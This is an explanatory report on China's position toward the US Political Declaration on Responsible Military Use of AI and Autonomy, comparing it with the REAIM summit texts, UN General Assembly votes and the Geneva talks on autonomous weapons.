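# China and the US Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI

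## What the declaration says and how states endorse it

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is a short, non-binding text about how armed forces should develop and use AI. The US State Department published the first version on 16 February 2023, but no other government publicly joined it. The department released a revised version that November with the endorsement of 45 other states. China has not endorsed either version.

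The declaration covers much more than autonomous weapons, the subject of much of the public argument about AI in war. These weapons, which diplomats call lethal autonomous weapons systems, can select and attack targets without further human action once activated. In *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a paragraph-by-paragraph commentary, Steene and Jenks (2023) insist that "military AI capabilities" is not a euphemism for such weapons. The phrase also covers software that helps commanders make decisions, systems that sift intelligence, and programs for payroll, recruitment and promotion. Shawn Steene advises the Pentagon on autonomous weapons policy and helped draft the declaration, so the commentary is close to an official reading, though it also has the stated aim of promoting the declaration.

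A political declaration is a promise that, unlike a treaty, creates no new legal duty and needs no ratification. It may help build a norm, a shared expectation of how states behave, which others can cite when a state falls short.

Governments were already arguing about autonomous weapons in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN-linked treaty. Its expert group, created in 2016, decides by consensus, so a single state can block a result. By 2023 the group had not even agreed on how to define the weapons it was discussing, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note in the American Journal of International Law. The group is still working on "elements of an instrument", and more than 70 states now regard its draft as a basis for negotiations, as the title of Automated Decision Research's *Over 70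 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) indicates.

The REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) summits are newer and cover all kinds of military AI. The Netherlands and South Korea organised the first in The Hague in February 2023, and summits in Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña in 2026 followed. The United States unveiled the declaration on the last day of the Hague summit. The summit's own Call to Action is a separate document, which China did support.

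### The ten measures

The November text of the *Political Declaration* has an introduction, ten measures, six commitments and some loose definitions. It fits on two pages.

Under the declaration, states should take "appropriate steps, such as legal reviews", to ensure that they use military AI consistently with their legal obligations, above all those under international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict. They should also consider how AI could improve the protection of civilians. Steene and Jenks read this as an invitation to go beyond what the law already requires.

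Under the declaration, senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of systems with "high-consequence applications". This provision is modeled on Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, which was issued in 2012 and last updated in January 2023. With some exceptions, the directive requires senior officials to review an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding.

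The measure on bias has a similar origin, following one of the Pentagon's own ethical principles almost word for word. States should minimise "unintended" bias, a wording that leaves room for deliberate preferences. An army may want its promotion software to favour linguists, for instance, and Steene and Jenks see nothing wrong with that if the choice is deliberate.

Several measures cover the people involved with a system, who should exercise "appropriate care". Those who use it or approve its use should be trained well enough to understand its limits and resist automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's recommendation without thinking about it. Under the remaining measures, each system should have a well-defined use, documentation that the state's own defence staff can audit, rigorous testing throughout its life, and safeguards against failure, such as the ability to switch it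 off.

Suppose an army wants to field software that searches drone video for likely rocket launchers and marks them for an analyst, who passes them to a commander. An endorsing state would first define the tool's purpose, such as spotting launchers in open country, and design it for that. Its lawyers would check whether soldiers could use the tool lawfully, and its planners would ask whether it could also warn of nearby civilians. A senior official would oversee both development and fielding. Directive 3000.09 requires its special review only for autonomous weapons, but the declaration's broader phrase about high-consequence applications would cover this tool too. Engineers would check the data for bias, since a model trained on desert footage may mistake farm lorries for launchers elsewhere. They would test the tool before fielding it and keep testing it afterwards, especially if it continues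 to learn. The analysts would study its typical mistakes. The army would also need a way to detect when the tool had gone wrong and turn it off.

The declaration's measures set no acceptable error rate, no minimum time for a person to review each target, and no category of target that is off limits. They give foreign governments no right of inspection, and Steene and Jenks say explicitly that the auditing measure applies only within the state's own defence establishment. The public is entitled to "appropriate information" about implementation, but each state decides what is appropriate.

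### From the February text to the November text

Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* gives the February text's twelve points in full. The revision made substantive changes to them.

| Subject | February text | November text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear weapons | Human control over all actions critical to decisions on their use | No mention |
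| Human judgment | "Appropriate care, including appropriate levels of human judgment" | "Appropriate care" |
| Switching off | States should build in the ability to disengage or deactivate a system | Deactivation is one example of an "appropriate" safeguard |
| Law | "Effective steps" so that forces use AI only in lawful ways | "Appropriate steps"; new call to consider using AI to protect civilians |
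| Senior oversight | "All" high-consequence systems | No "all"; officials should oversee "effectively and appropriately" |
| Auditing | Auditable methods, data and documentation | Transparent to and auditable by the state's own "relevant defense personnel" |
| Training | Understand what a system can and cannot do | The same, plus automation bias |
| Principles | "Adopt, publish, and implement" them | Adopt and implement them; release "appropriate information" |
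| Exports | Discuss how to apply the practices to arms exports | No mention |

Some of the changes strengthened the declaration. The November version added a warning about automation bias and a sentence on protecting civilians. Its introduction also requires all military use of AI to comply with applicable international law, whereas the State Department's February version tied AI to the law only in armed conflict. Overall, though, the drafters loosened the text. The clearest case is the off switch, which the February version called for designing into every system and the November version mentions only as an example.

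The nuclear clause matters most for the question of China. In February the United States proposed that states keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on the use of nuclear weapons. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* treated this as a central point of the proposal. France, the United Kingdom and the United States had already used this wording to make the same commitment for themselves in a 2022 working paper, as SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, notes.

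The clause is absent from the November text. *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, refers to "the nuclear norms that were removed from the original version" and urges the United States to seek consensus on them, which suggests that they were removed for lack of consensus. Neither Steene and Jenks nor the State Department's launch statement gives a reason for the removal.

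The November text does not commit the states that endorsed it to keeping humans in charge of nuclear weapons. A clause on this was removed before any country other than the US had publicly endorsed the declaration. China's absence therefore does not show that Beijing has refused to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons or wants to automate nuclear launch.

### Endorsing, and who has done it

To endorse the declaration, a government tells the United States that it supports the text and makes its support public. It also commits to implementing the measures, continuing to talk with the other endorsers, and promoting the measures to everyone else, though no organization checks whether it does.

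For eight months, no other state endorsed the declaration. On 1 November 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris announced the first group of endorsers in London. Steene and Jenks count 32 states in that group, while Fox Business's *US initiative for 'responsible' military use of AI picks up support* reports 31. By 13 November, the U.S. State Department's launch statement (2023) listed 45 besides the United States. Most are European, but the list also includes Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Canada, Morocco, Libya, Liberia and Malawi. Breaking Defense, a trade news site, put the total at 53 in March 2024. The last official figure that can be found is "almost 60 nations", which Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks gave on 29 October 2024, according to DefenseScoop's *Nearly 60 militaries now endorse U.S.-launched pledge on 'responsible AI'* (2024). DefenseScoop used archived web pages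 to identify later endorsers, including Ukraine, Israel, New Zealand, Panama and Ethiopia. Some of the differences between these totals probably come from whether the United States is counted.

China had not endorsed the declaration as of March 2024, and Breaking Defense noted that month that neither had Russia, Iran, North Korea, India or most Arab and Muslim-majority countries. India's absence is notable because the United States had courted it for years as a defence partner.

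Endorsement led to some activity. According to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024), the State Department brought together 161 participants from 60 countries in College Park, Maryland, in March 2024. They planned three working groups, chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States. Fourteen of the countries had not endorsed the declaration and attended as observers. GovConExec reported that the group would meet again in 2025.

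### Is the text too weak?

Campaigners for a treaty immediately criticized the declaration as weak. Stop Killer Robots' *USA announces feeble Political Declaration* (2023) ranked the February text among the weakest proposals that states had made in the UN discussions, alongside Russia's. The coalition's sharpest complaint was that the United States had undercut its own position. In Geneva it had joined Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom in a paper accepting that states must prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, and the declaration did neither. It did not ban weapons that people cannot meaningfully control or weapons that target people, and it did not limit where or for how long a system may operate. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023) was milder but also called for more.

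A narrower dispute concerned the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which comes from Directive 3000.09. Treaty campaigners prefer "meaningful human control" because they want a standard that a weapon can fail. Human Rights Watch, which also favours binding law, pressed the United States to explain what "appropriate" meant. The November text dropped the phrase without adding anything stronger, though "appropriate" and "appropriately" together still occur ten times in its two pages.

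That word can be defended. Steene and Jenks argue that testing and safeguards should be stricter when the consequences of failure are worse, and a text that covers both payroll software and missiles can hardly set one level for everything. The broader US argument for a modest text was based on what governments could agree to at the time. A senior State Department official told Breaking Defense that the Geneva talks were productive and that Washington was not trying to bypass them. The official added that disagreements there would continue and that it would be unwise to "let those disagreements stop us, collectively, from making progress where we can". Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University, quoted in CNAS's *The US and 30 Other Nations Agree to Set Guardrails*, called the measures "common sense agreements that everyone would agree to" and thought they might lead to binding rules.

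The two sides are partly discussing different things. The critics are right that the declaration forbids nothing, and it is thin as a set of rules for autonomous weapons. But it is more useful than they allow as a checklist for a defence ministry buying its first AI tools. If Kahn is right that any responsible military would accept these measures anyway, then endorsing them is weak evidence of how a state differs from its rivals, and declining them may be equally weak evidence.

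### The declaration under the Trump administration

Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. His administration has issued no known official statement on the declaration, either to reaffirm it or to withdraw from it.

The silence is noticeable because US officials have spoken about military AI several times. In October 2025 the United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), prepared for the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, claimed that the country sets "the global gold standard for responsible military use of AI". It also rejected any control of AI through the UN. The delegation then voted against a resolution on military AI and said in its *Explanation of vote* that it would "welcome engagement with nations on this topic outside the UN". The declaration fits that description, but the delegation did not mention it,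 although nearly 60 states had endorsed it. The delegation cited the Pentagon's weapons policy and ethical principles as proof of American leadership instead. The full Assembly later adopted the resolution by 167 votes to 5, according to the United Nations record of the meeting. The US endorsement of the declaration still formally stands, but these statements give little sign that anyone in Washington is still working on it.

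Trump issued his own policy on 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It replaces a Biden-era memorandum, NSM-25, and mainly aims to speed up AI adoption. It does not mention the declaration, but much of it is similar. It requires testing and evaluation, and orders standard methods for both within 120 days. It also calls for a training curriculum on the limitations of AI and keeps commanders and agency heads accountable. Systems must be "controllable", which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed".

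The memorandum also differs from the declaration in several ways. It refers to "applicable laws" and the Constitution but never names international humanitarian law. It prohibits "ideological bias", which is different from the unintended bias the declaration addresses. It does not mention nuclear weapons. The declaration treats deactivation purely as a safeguard, while the memorandum also restricts who can do it. No company may be able to disable a system that US forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval.

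The memorandum also gave the Secretary of War, the administration's new title for the defense secretary, 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, until 3 September 2026. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* appeared, and no published version has been found since. If the new directive weakens the senior reviews, it will change the American practice that served as the model for the declaration's wording on oversight, but not the wording itself.

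## Which military AI documents China signed and which it did not

Between February 2023 and February 2026, the United States and the three REAIM summits issued four political texts on military AI, none of them legally binding. China supported one and the United States supported three. Governments only agreed to be listed as supporters, though news reports often say they "signed" the texts.

| Document | Date and sponsor | What it asked of states | United States | China |
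| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Call to Action | 16 February 2023; REAIM summit in The Hague | Keep humans accountable, exchange lessons, write national strategies; no concrete measures | Supported | Supported |
| Political Declaration | 16 February 2023, revised that November; United States | Ten measures for armed forces, including testing, training and senior oversight | Sponsor | Did not endorse |
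| Blueprint for Action | 10 September 2024; REAIM summit in Seoul | General principles, plus human control over nuclear weapons use | Supported | Did not support |
| A Coruña declaration | 5 February 2026; REAIM summit in Spain | Practical steps such as risk assessments, audit trails and incident reporting | Did not support | Did not support |

### The Hague: two texts on one day

The Call to Action, which REAIM (2023) issued at the end of the Hague summit, has 25 points, and hardly any of them would require a defence ministry to change what it does. In many of them the supporters only "recognise", "acknowledge" or "note" something, including that a military which adopts AI too slowly may be at a disadvantage. Their firmest promise is that they "will work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable" for decisions. The document also invites states to write national strategies,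 train their personnel and share good practice. It does not mention nuclear or autonomous weapons.

China's support for this text may also have taken very little effort. *Governing the impact of artificial intelligence on international peace and security*, Boulanin's chapter in the SIPRI Yearbook, reports complaints from some delegations that a small group of mainly Western states had drafted the text and circulated it very late. The organisers then listed every participating state as an endorser unless it opted out. China did not opt out, although India, Brazil and South Africa stayed off the list. Chinese commentators treated the result as a real agreement. Sun and Zhao (2023), in *With AI, best choice is cooperation*, called it "a valuable consensus for security governance".

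Reports differ on how many countries joined. The list that the Dutch government (2023) published has 57 names, including China and the United States, and Boulanin also counts 57, out of 80 participating countries. The higher figure of "more than 60" comes from early press coverage, such as Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military artificial intelligence*, and many others repeated it, including Sun and Zhao. No source explains the difference, but the opt-out rule might, since a provisional total would have fallen as governments asked to come off the list. TechSpot, a technology news site, wrongly reported that every attending country except Israel had signed.

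The United States presented its own declaration at the same summit on the same day. According to Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*, neither document refers to the other, and their relationship was unclear even to specialists at the time. The Associated Press' *U.S. launches artificial intelligence military use initiative* (2023) covered the American text, while Reuters led with the Call to Action and included the American proposal in the same story. Readers could easily conclude, mistakenly, that the summit had produced a single agreement, proposed by Washington and signed by Beijing.

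An article on the website of the IET, a professional body for engineers, shows how the two documents get confused. It describes the US proposal for "a declaration" and, a few lines later, states that "the US and China signed the declaration alongside more than 60 nations". The writer probably meant the Call to Action, since the number matches and the article quotes from that text. But the sentence as written means that China signed the US declaration, which no country other than the United States had publicly joined at that point. China was also absent from the State Department's list of endorsers that November.

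Russia did not endorse the Call to Action, and the claim that it did is another recurring error. At least one online summary makes this claim even though it also notes that Russia did not take part in the summit. The organisers had not invited Russia, because of its invasion of Ukraine, and it is not on the Dutch list. Just Security correctly reported that the supporters included every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia.

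### Seoul: the nuclear sentence

The Blueprint for Action, the closing text of REAIM (2024), has 20 points and is somewhat more specific. It names the uses of AI that deserve most attention, among them weapons, software that supports combat decisions, cyber operations and electronic warfare. It also has a short list of principles, including that humans can never transfer responsibility to machines and that personnel should be able to "understand, explain, trace and trust" what a system produces. The supporters promise only further discussion of practical matters such as testing protocols and national oversight.

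The South Korean Foreign Ministry's *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024) reported that 61 states supported the summit's blueprint on military AI use and that more than 90 governments were represented. China sent a delegation but was among the roughly 30 that did not back the blueprint, according to DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* (2024). Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, told Reuters that "we will never have the whole world on board". Giacomo Persi Paoli of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) thought that moving too fast might put many countries off altogether.

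South Korean officials said that the Blueprint and the American declaration covered many of the same points, according to Dawn's *South Korea summit announces ‘blueprint’ for using AI in military* (2024). The Blueprint's supporters "acknowledge" the declaration by name, in a list that includes the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons and other forums. China would therefore have had to acknowledge the declaration to join, but not endorse it. There is no evidence that this was an obstacle for Beijing.

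Most of the confusion about Seoul comes from the second half of point 5, where the supporters call it "especially crucial to maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical" to decisions on using nuclear weapons. The United States had proposed this wording in its February text and dropped it by November. The wording led to AFP's headline *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024), published by Fortune. Computing ran a similar one, *China refuses to sign agreement on AI control of nuclear weapons*.

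Contrary to the headline, the Blueprint does not ban AI from nuclear forces. A state could follow it and still use AI to sift warning data, as long as people controlled the decision to use nuclear weapons and were involved in the steps leading to it. The nuclear wording is only part of one of the document's twenty points, so a government could decline to endorse it for some other reason. About 30 other governments also did not endorse it, and nobody inferred that they all wanted AI to launch nuclear weapons.

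AFP's story was more careful than the headline. It says the agreement "was not signed by China" and does not use the words "refuses" or "ban". Another site ran the same AFP story under the title *Humans not AI should control nuclear weapons* (2024). Two months after the summit, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden jointly affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that China had rejected that principle in Seoul.

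### A Coruña: both powers stay out

*Pathways to Action* (REAIM, 2026), the third summit's declaration, is the most practical of the three REAIM texts. It asks states to carry out legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons and to consider assessing risks before deployment. States should also test each system for defined uses, keep audit trails and set up ways to report incidents. The declaration suggests that each country appoint a national contact, such as a "Chief Responsible AI Officer". Between states, it proposes voluntary information exchanges, visits to facilities where feasible, and arrangements for communicating in a crisis. Under the declaration, decision-support software should "support, not replace" human judgment. It also warns that artificial general intelligence or superintelligence might outpace methods of checking that systems are safe. It mentions neither nuclear weapons nor the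 American declaration.

Only 35 of the 85 countries attending supported the A Coruña declaration on the day, according to a Reuters report carried by Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper. The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) includes a running list of supporters, which has since grown to 45. The list includes Austria, which had not endorsed the Call to Action, but still does not include the United States or China.

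Delegates gave Reuters several reasons for the low turnout. Some said that tension between the United States and its European allies, and uncertainty about the future of the relationship, had made countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. The lists offer some support for this. Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which all depend heavily on American protection, supported the Call to Action alongside the United States in 2023 but are not on the Spanish list. But Reuters does not name any government that held back for this reason, and many other American allies, including the United Kingdom, Germany and Japan, signed.

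Yasmin Afina, a UNIDIR researcher who advised on the process, pointed to the text itself, saying some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies even without a legal obligation. Brekelmans said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because they want responsible limits on military AI but do not want to limit themselves while their rivals race ahead. He named Russia and China as the countries "moving very fast". His own country, the Netherlands, signed anyway. Neither he nor Afina was explaining the Chinese or American decision in particular.

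The Reuters report also wrongly describes the countries that supported the texts in The Hague and Seoul as "excluding China but including the United States". China did not support the Seoul text, but the Dutch list shows that it supported the one in The Hague. The error makes China's mixed record look like consistent rejection.

### Did China refuse?

The public record contains neither a US request that China join the Political Declaration nor a Chinese refusal, though Washington may have asked China privately. At the Hague summit, Bonnie Jenkins, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, did invite "all states" to join in implementing international norms. In written answers to Breaking Defense two weeks later, the State Department (2023) said that it looked forward to "further engaging other states" on the declaration. It did not mention any approach to Beijing, and it contrasted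 American openness with "the opaque policies of Russia and China".

No known official Chinese statement names the declaration. At the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Regular Press Conference* (2023) on the day after the launch, reporters asked about the Chinese balloon that the United States had just shot down, but not about the summit or the declaration. On 30 November 2023, about two weeks after the State Department released the revised version, a reporter asked the Chinese Defence Ministry (2023) for its position on military AI, in a question about reports of a possible agreement between China and the United States. The spokesman, Wu Qian, talked about Xi's AI governance initiative and the papers China had submitted to the UN, but did not mention the declaration.

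Chinese officials also said little about the Blueprint. After the Seoul summit, Fox News (2024) wrote that the foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning, "when pressed", had not said why China stayed out. But according to the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on September 11, 2024* (2024), nobody asked her why China had not supported the document, so little can be inferred from her not giving a reason. Dragon TV, a Chinese broadcaster, noted that China had attended and asked her to share more details. She described the delegation's principles and said that China would remain "open and constructive". The Chinese embassy in Seoul did not immediately answer AFP's request for comment.

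The closest thing to a Chinese acknowledgement that China did not back the Blueprint is an article in the Global Times, a state newspaper. *Chinese delegation elaborates on China’s principles of AI governance at summit* (2024) complained that Reuters and other foreign media had "hyped" the decision, but it did not dispute the decision or give a reason for it.

China can fairly be said to have declined to support the final texts of the Seoul and A Coruña summits, but "refused" is too strong a word for either text or for the American declaration. China sent a delegation to each summit, led by a deputy head of the foreign ministry's arms control department. The Global Times reported that Ma Shengkun led the 2024 delegation, and Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* says Li Chijiang led the one in 2026. Other delegations backed the final texts,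 and China's did not. For the American declaration, the public record shows only that China's name is missing.

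## China's reasons and the accusations on both sides

No known Chinese statement mentions the Political Declaration, so China's reasons can only be inferred from what its officials say about military AI in general. Their argument has hardly changed since 2021. They want countries to stop seeking absolute military advantage and to keep weapons under human control, and they want the rules to come from the United Nations.

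### The argument since 2021

China set out its views most fully in a position paper on military AI, which its disarmament ambassador, Li Song, presented to a CCW conference in December 2021. China accepted that states would go on developing advanced weapons, but asked them, especially major powers, not to seek absolute military advantage or use AI to pursue hegemony. It also called for human control of weapons, respect for international humanitarian law and management of systems according to risk, though it did not say which systems were risky. It wanted all countries to be able to take part in making the rules, and warned against drawing ideological lines or stretching the idea of national security to keep technology from others. That last complaint was about trade as much as war, as the United States had by then spent more than two years restricting sales of advanced technology to Huawei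 and other Chinese companies.

Tan Jian, China's representative at the Hague summit in February 2023, made the same case. He urged governments to work through the UN and to "oppose seeking absolute military advantage and hegemony through AI", according to *China urges unity of all nations for 'responsible' use of military AI* (2023), a report by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN. He also objected to artificial barriers to science and technology, and pointed out that China had already sent the UN two proposals, one on regulating military AI and one on AI ethics.

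Tan's preference for the UN cannot fully explain why China did not endorse the US declaration, since China supported the summit's own Call to Action, which was not a UN document either.

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. It is mainly about civilian AI and contains little more on military uses than a call for countries, especially major ones, to be prudent and responsible. It is more pointed in opposing exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI development and supporting talks within the UN on a new international body to govern AI.

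The most recent full statement came from Li Chijiang, the foreign ministry official who led the Chinese delegation at A Coruña in February 2026. In the ministry's account, which Geopolitechs translated, he urged countries to "abandon the obsession with absolute military advantage" and to ensure that weapons "always remain under human control". He wanted governance frameworks to rest on "broad consensus", with the UN playing "its due role". He said China would press ahead with military "intelligentization", the Chinese term for building AI into the armed forces, but would not enter an arms race and would keep its policies transparent.

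Two objections to the American declaration can be inferred from this. One is that it came from the wrong forum, and the other is that it came from the country with the most to gain from preserving the current balance. Neither is an objection to the testing, training and senior oversight that the declaration asks for.

### The weapons China would ban

China has been more specific about autonomous weapons. In April 2018 its delegation to the CCW expert group in Geneva called for a new protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, and stressed that the ban would cover only their use. States could still research, build, stockpile and sell them. The 1925 Geneva Protocol set a precedent by prohibiting the use of poison gas in war but not its production, and several powers kept large stocks for decades afterwards.

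How much a ban on use would achieve depends on which weapons it covers. In a working paper for the expert group in 2022, China divided autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which states should prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which they should regulate. It gave the unacceptable ones five basic characteristics, most of which it had already listed in 2018:

- **Lethality:** the weapon carries a sufficient lethal payload.
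- **Autonomy:** no human intervenes or exercises control at any point while it carries out its task.
- **Impossibility of termination:** once it has started, nobody can stop it.
- **Indiscriminate killing:** it kills and maims regardless of conditions, circumstances or targets.
- **Evolution:** it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

The paper allows for further characteristics and does not state that a weapon must have all five to be unacceptable. But the list makes little sense unless all five are required, since lethality alone would make every missile unacceptable.

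A loitering munition is a small drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. An army could program one to search for the signals of air-defence radars and dive on the first it detects without an operator's approval, though the operator could call it back until the final dive. Many people would call this an autonomous weapon. It would also fit the working description that the expert group's chair circulated in March 2026, which was based on whether a system can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention.

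The munition would fall far outside China's ban. It is lethal, but the operator can recall it, so termination is possible, and the recall link also makes it hard to argue that human control is absent throughout. It attacks only radars, so it does not kill regardless of target. If its software stays the same during the flight, it does not evolve either. It therefore lacks three or four of the characteristics, and lacking just one would be enough to take it out of the unacceptable class.

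Removing the recall link would not bring the munition under China's proposed ban, because it would still target only radars. To be banned, it would also have to attack indiscriminately. The law of armed conflict already forbids such attacks, and few commanders would want a weapon they could neither aim nor stop. China's proposal therefore adds very little to existing law.

The standard for "acceptable" weapons is demanding. They may be highly autonomous, but they must always remain under human control, people must be able to suspend them at any time, and their use must comply with humanitarian law. If the enemy jams the radio link and the operator can no longer recall a munition, it is not acceptable, because nobody can suspend it, but it still discriminates between targets too well to count as unacceptable. China's paper does not settle what should happen to weapons in this gap, which matters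 because jamming is so common in modern war. If "at any time" means what it appears to mean, China has proposed strict regulation of autonomous weapons but a prohibition that would cover almost none of them.

### How the two countries voted at the UN

Chinese officials say the UN should make the rules, so China's votes there are a fair test of their sincerity. The General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023 and took up military AI more broadly in 2024. Its resolutions are recommendations that pass by majority, and no state can veto them.

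| Resolution | For–against–abstaining | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomous weapons, committee vote, November 2023 | 164–5–8 | For | Abstained |
| Autonomous weapons, Assembly vote, December 2024 | 166–3–15 | Not against | Not against |
| Autonomous weapons, Assembly vote, December 2025 | 164–6–7 | Against | Abstained |
| Autonomous weapons, October 2026 | 163 in favour | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
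| Military AI, committee vote, November 2024 | 165–2–6 | For | Neither against nor abstaining |
| Military AI, Assembly vote, December 2025 | 167–5–5 | Against | Neither against nor abstaining |

The 2023 positions come from *Large majority against killer robots* (2023), and CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons* also lists China as abstaining. For the December 2024 vote, the United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain* names only the states that voted against, which were Belarus, North Korea and Russia. The 2026 total comes from Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

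China's votes on military AI are consistent with its speeches. It almost certainly voted for the 2025 resolution. In committee, delegations voted on many of the paragraphs separately, and the United Nations record shows that China supported the first paragraph while the United States abstained. The resolution asked for little. It arranged informal exchanges in Geneva, where states could discuss the Secretary-General's report on the subject and possible next steps, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) treats these discussions as a new forum for the subject.

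China's abstentions on autonomous weapons are harder to reconcile with its appeal to the UN. In the 2025 resolution, the General Assembly asked CCW members to complete the expert group's work "with a view to future negotiations", which is close to what China itself had called for in 2018. China may have disliked that the Assembly was starting a second process alongside the one in Geneva. In the 2023 resolution, for instance, the Assembly had asked the Secretary-General to collect views from governments and outside groups. That would be a coherent reason for abstaining, but it would also mean that China prefers one UN forum in particular, the CCW in Geneva, where it has a veto.

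The American votes changed much more. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, notes that the United States supported the military AI resolution in 2024 and opposed its successor a year later. The delegation warned of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over the technology, an exaggerated reading of a few days of informal talks. In December 2025 the United States also voted against a resolution demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI, as did Russia, France and the United Kingdom. China was not among the nine opponents, but it may have abstained rather than supported the text.

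### What one state can do in Geneva

The CCW's consensus rule gives each of its 128 member states a veto. A state rarely has to block a whole agreement, because it can object to the agenda, a sentence or a single verb, and the others must then weaken the text or end without an agreement. The states in favour of a treaty knew this when they began. The expert group's mandate, quoted by Automated Decision Research, was to formulate elements of an instrument "by consensus" and "without prejudging its nature". In September 2025, Brazil told the group on behalf of 42 countries that its draft was already good enough to start negotiations.

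The group finished its work a year later. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 128 countries agreed on a text defining the weapons, which was progress for a group that had spent years without a shared definition. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Magnus Løvold calls the group's report heavily watered down and blames the United States and Russia. Løvold works for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty.

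The CCW's review conference in November 2026 was the chance to move from this text to negotiations. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had set 2026 as the deadline for starting them, and seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had formally proposed doing so. Løvold's account of the week shows how the veto worked. Russia blocked the agenda on the Monday. A clear majority still backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but by Thursday evening delegations had put all the plan's operative parts in square brackets, which mark wording that not every delegation has accepted.

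On the last night, the majority made repeated concessions to win the support of Russia and the United States. It changed the "protocol" to an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the text still contained a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms, and by half past three they had been removed. The conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

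The agreement gives the talks two more years and leaves the legal status of the result open. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but conceded that it could also be viewed pessimistically, according to Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Activists at the talks accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language.

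Both accounts discuss who objected, and neither describes China as an obstacle. This is some evidence that it wasn't one, but it does not show that China wanted negotiations. The decisive meetings were held in private, and a government content with deadlock has no need to object when another government already is.

### The charges against China

In 2023 the State Department complained about "the opaque policies of Russia and China." Li Chijiang's promise to "maintain policy transparency" is the closest thing to a Chinese reply. China does publish its principles, and has repeated them consistently. But the American complaint is strong on the question of approval rules, because China has no known public counterpart to the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which specifies who must approve an autonomous weapon and when.

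A second charge is that China builds what it proposes to ban. Mark Esper, then the US defense secretary, told a conference in November 2019 that Chinese manufacturers were selling drones advertised as fully autonomous and able to carry out lethal strikes. Advertisements are poor evidence of what a drone can do. Even if the claims were true, the sales would not contradict China's stated position, because China had proposed banning only the use of such weapons and had defined them so narrowly that these drones would probably fall outside the ban. The narrowness of the proposal may be a more serious fault than hypocrisy. Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the Chinese military, described China's position as "strategic ambiguity" in a 2018 Lawfare article, meaning that China can speak in favour of a ban while keeping nearly all its options.

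China does not reject every text on military AI that other states write. It supported the Call to Action, which Western states had largely drafted. It also did not oppose the 2025 UN resolution on military AI, sponsored by the Netherlands and South Korea, which had started the REAIM summits. But both texts committed states to very little. China has yet to back a text on military AI written by others that would have required its armed forces to do something specific.

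The suspicion that China uses the UN to stall is harder to test. A government that wanted to look cooperative while avoiding limits would find the CCW ideal, but so would one that sincerely believed in universal rules. They would behave differently only if an agreement was close and no other country was blocking it, which has never happened in the Geneva talks. For now, the accusations of delay against Russia and the United States are better documented than those against China.

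### The charges against the United States

Chinese officials make their accusations indirectly. Tan and Li both criticised the pursuit of absolute military advantage without naming the United States, though it was clearly their target. Chinese commentators are more direct. After A Coruña, Jin Liang of the Beijing Daily, a newspaper run by the city's Communist Party committee, wrote that Washington avoids shared rules to protect its lead in military AI. According to Geopolitechs' summary, Jin accuses the United States of building "small-circle" rules with its allies and using the language of responsibility to contain its rivals.

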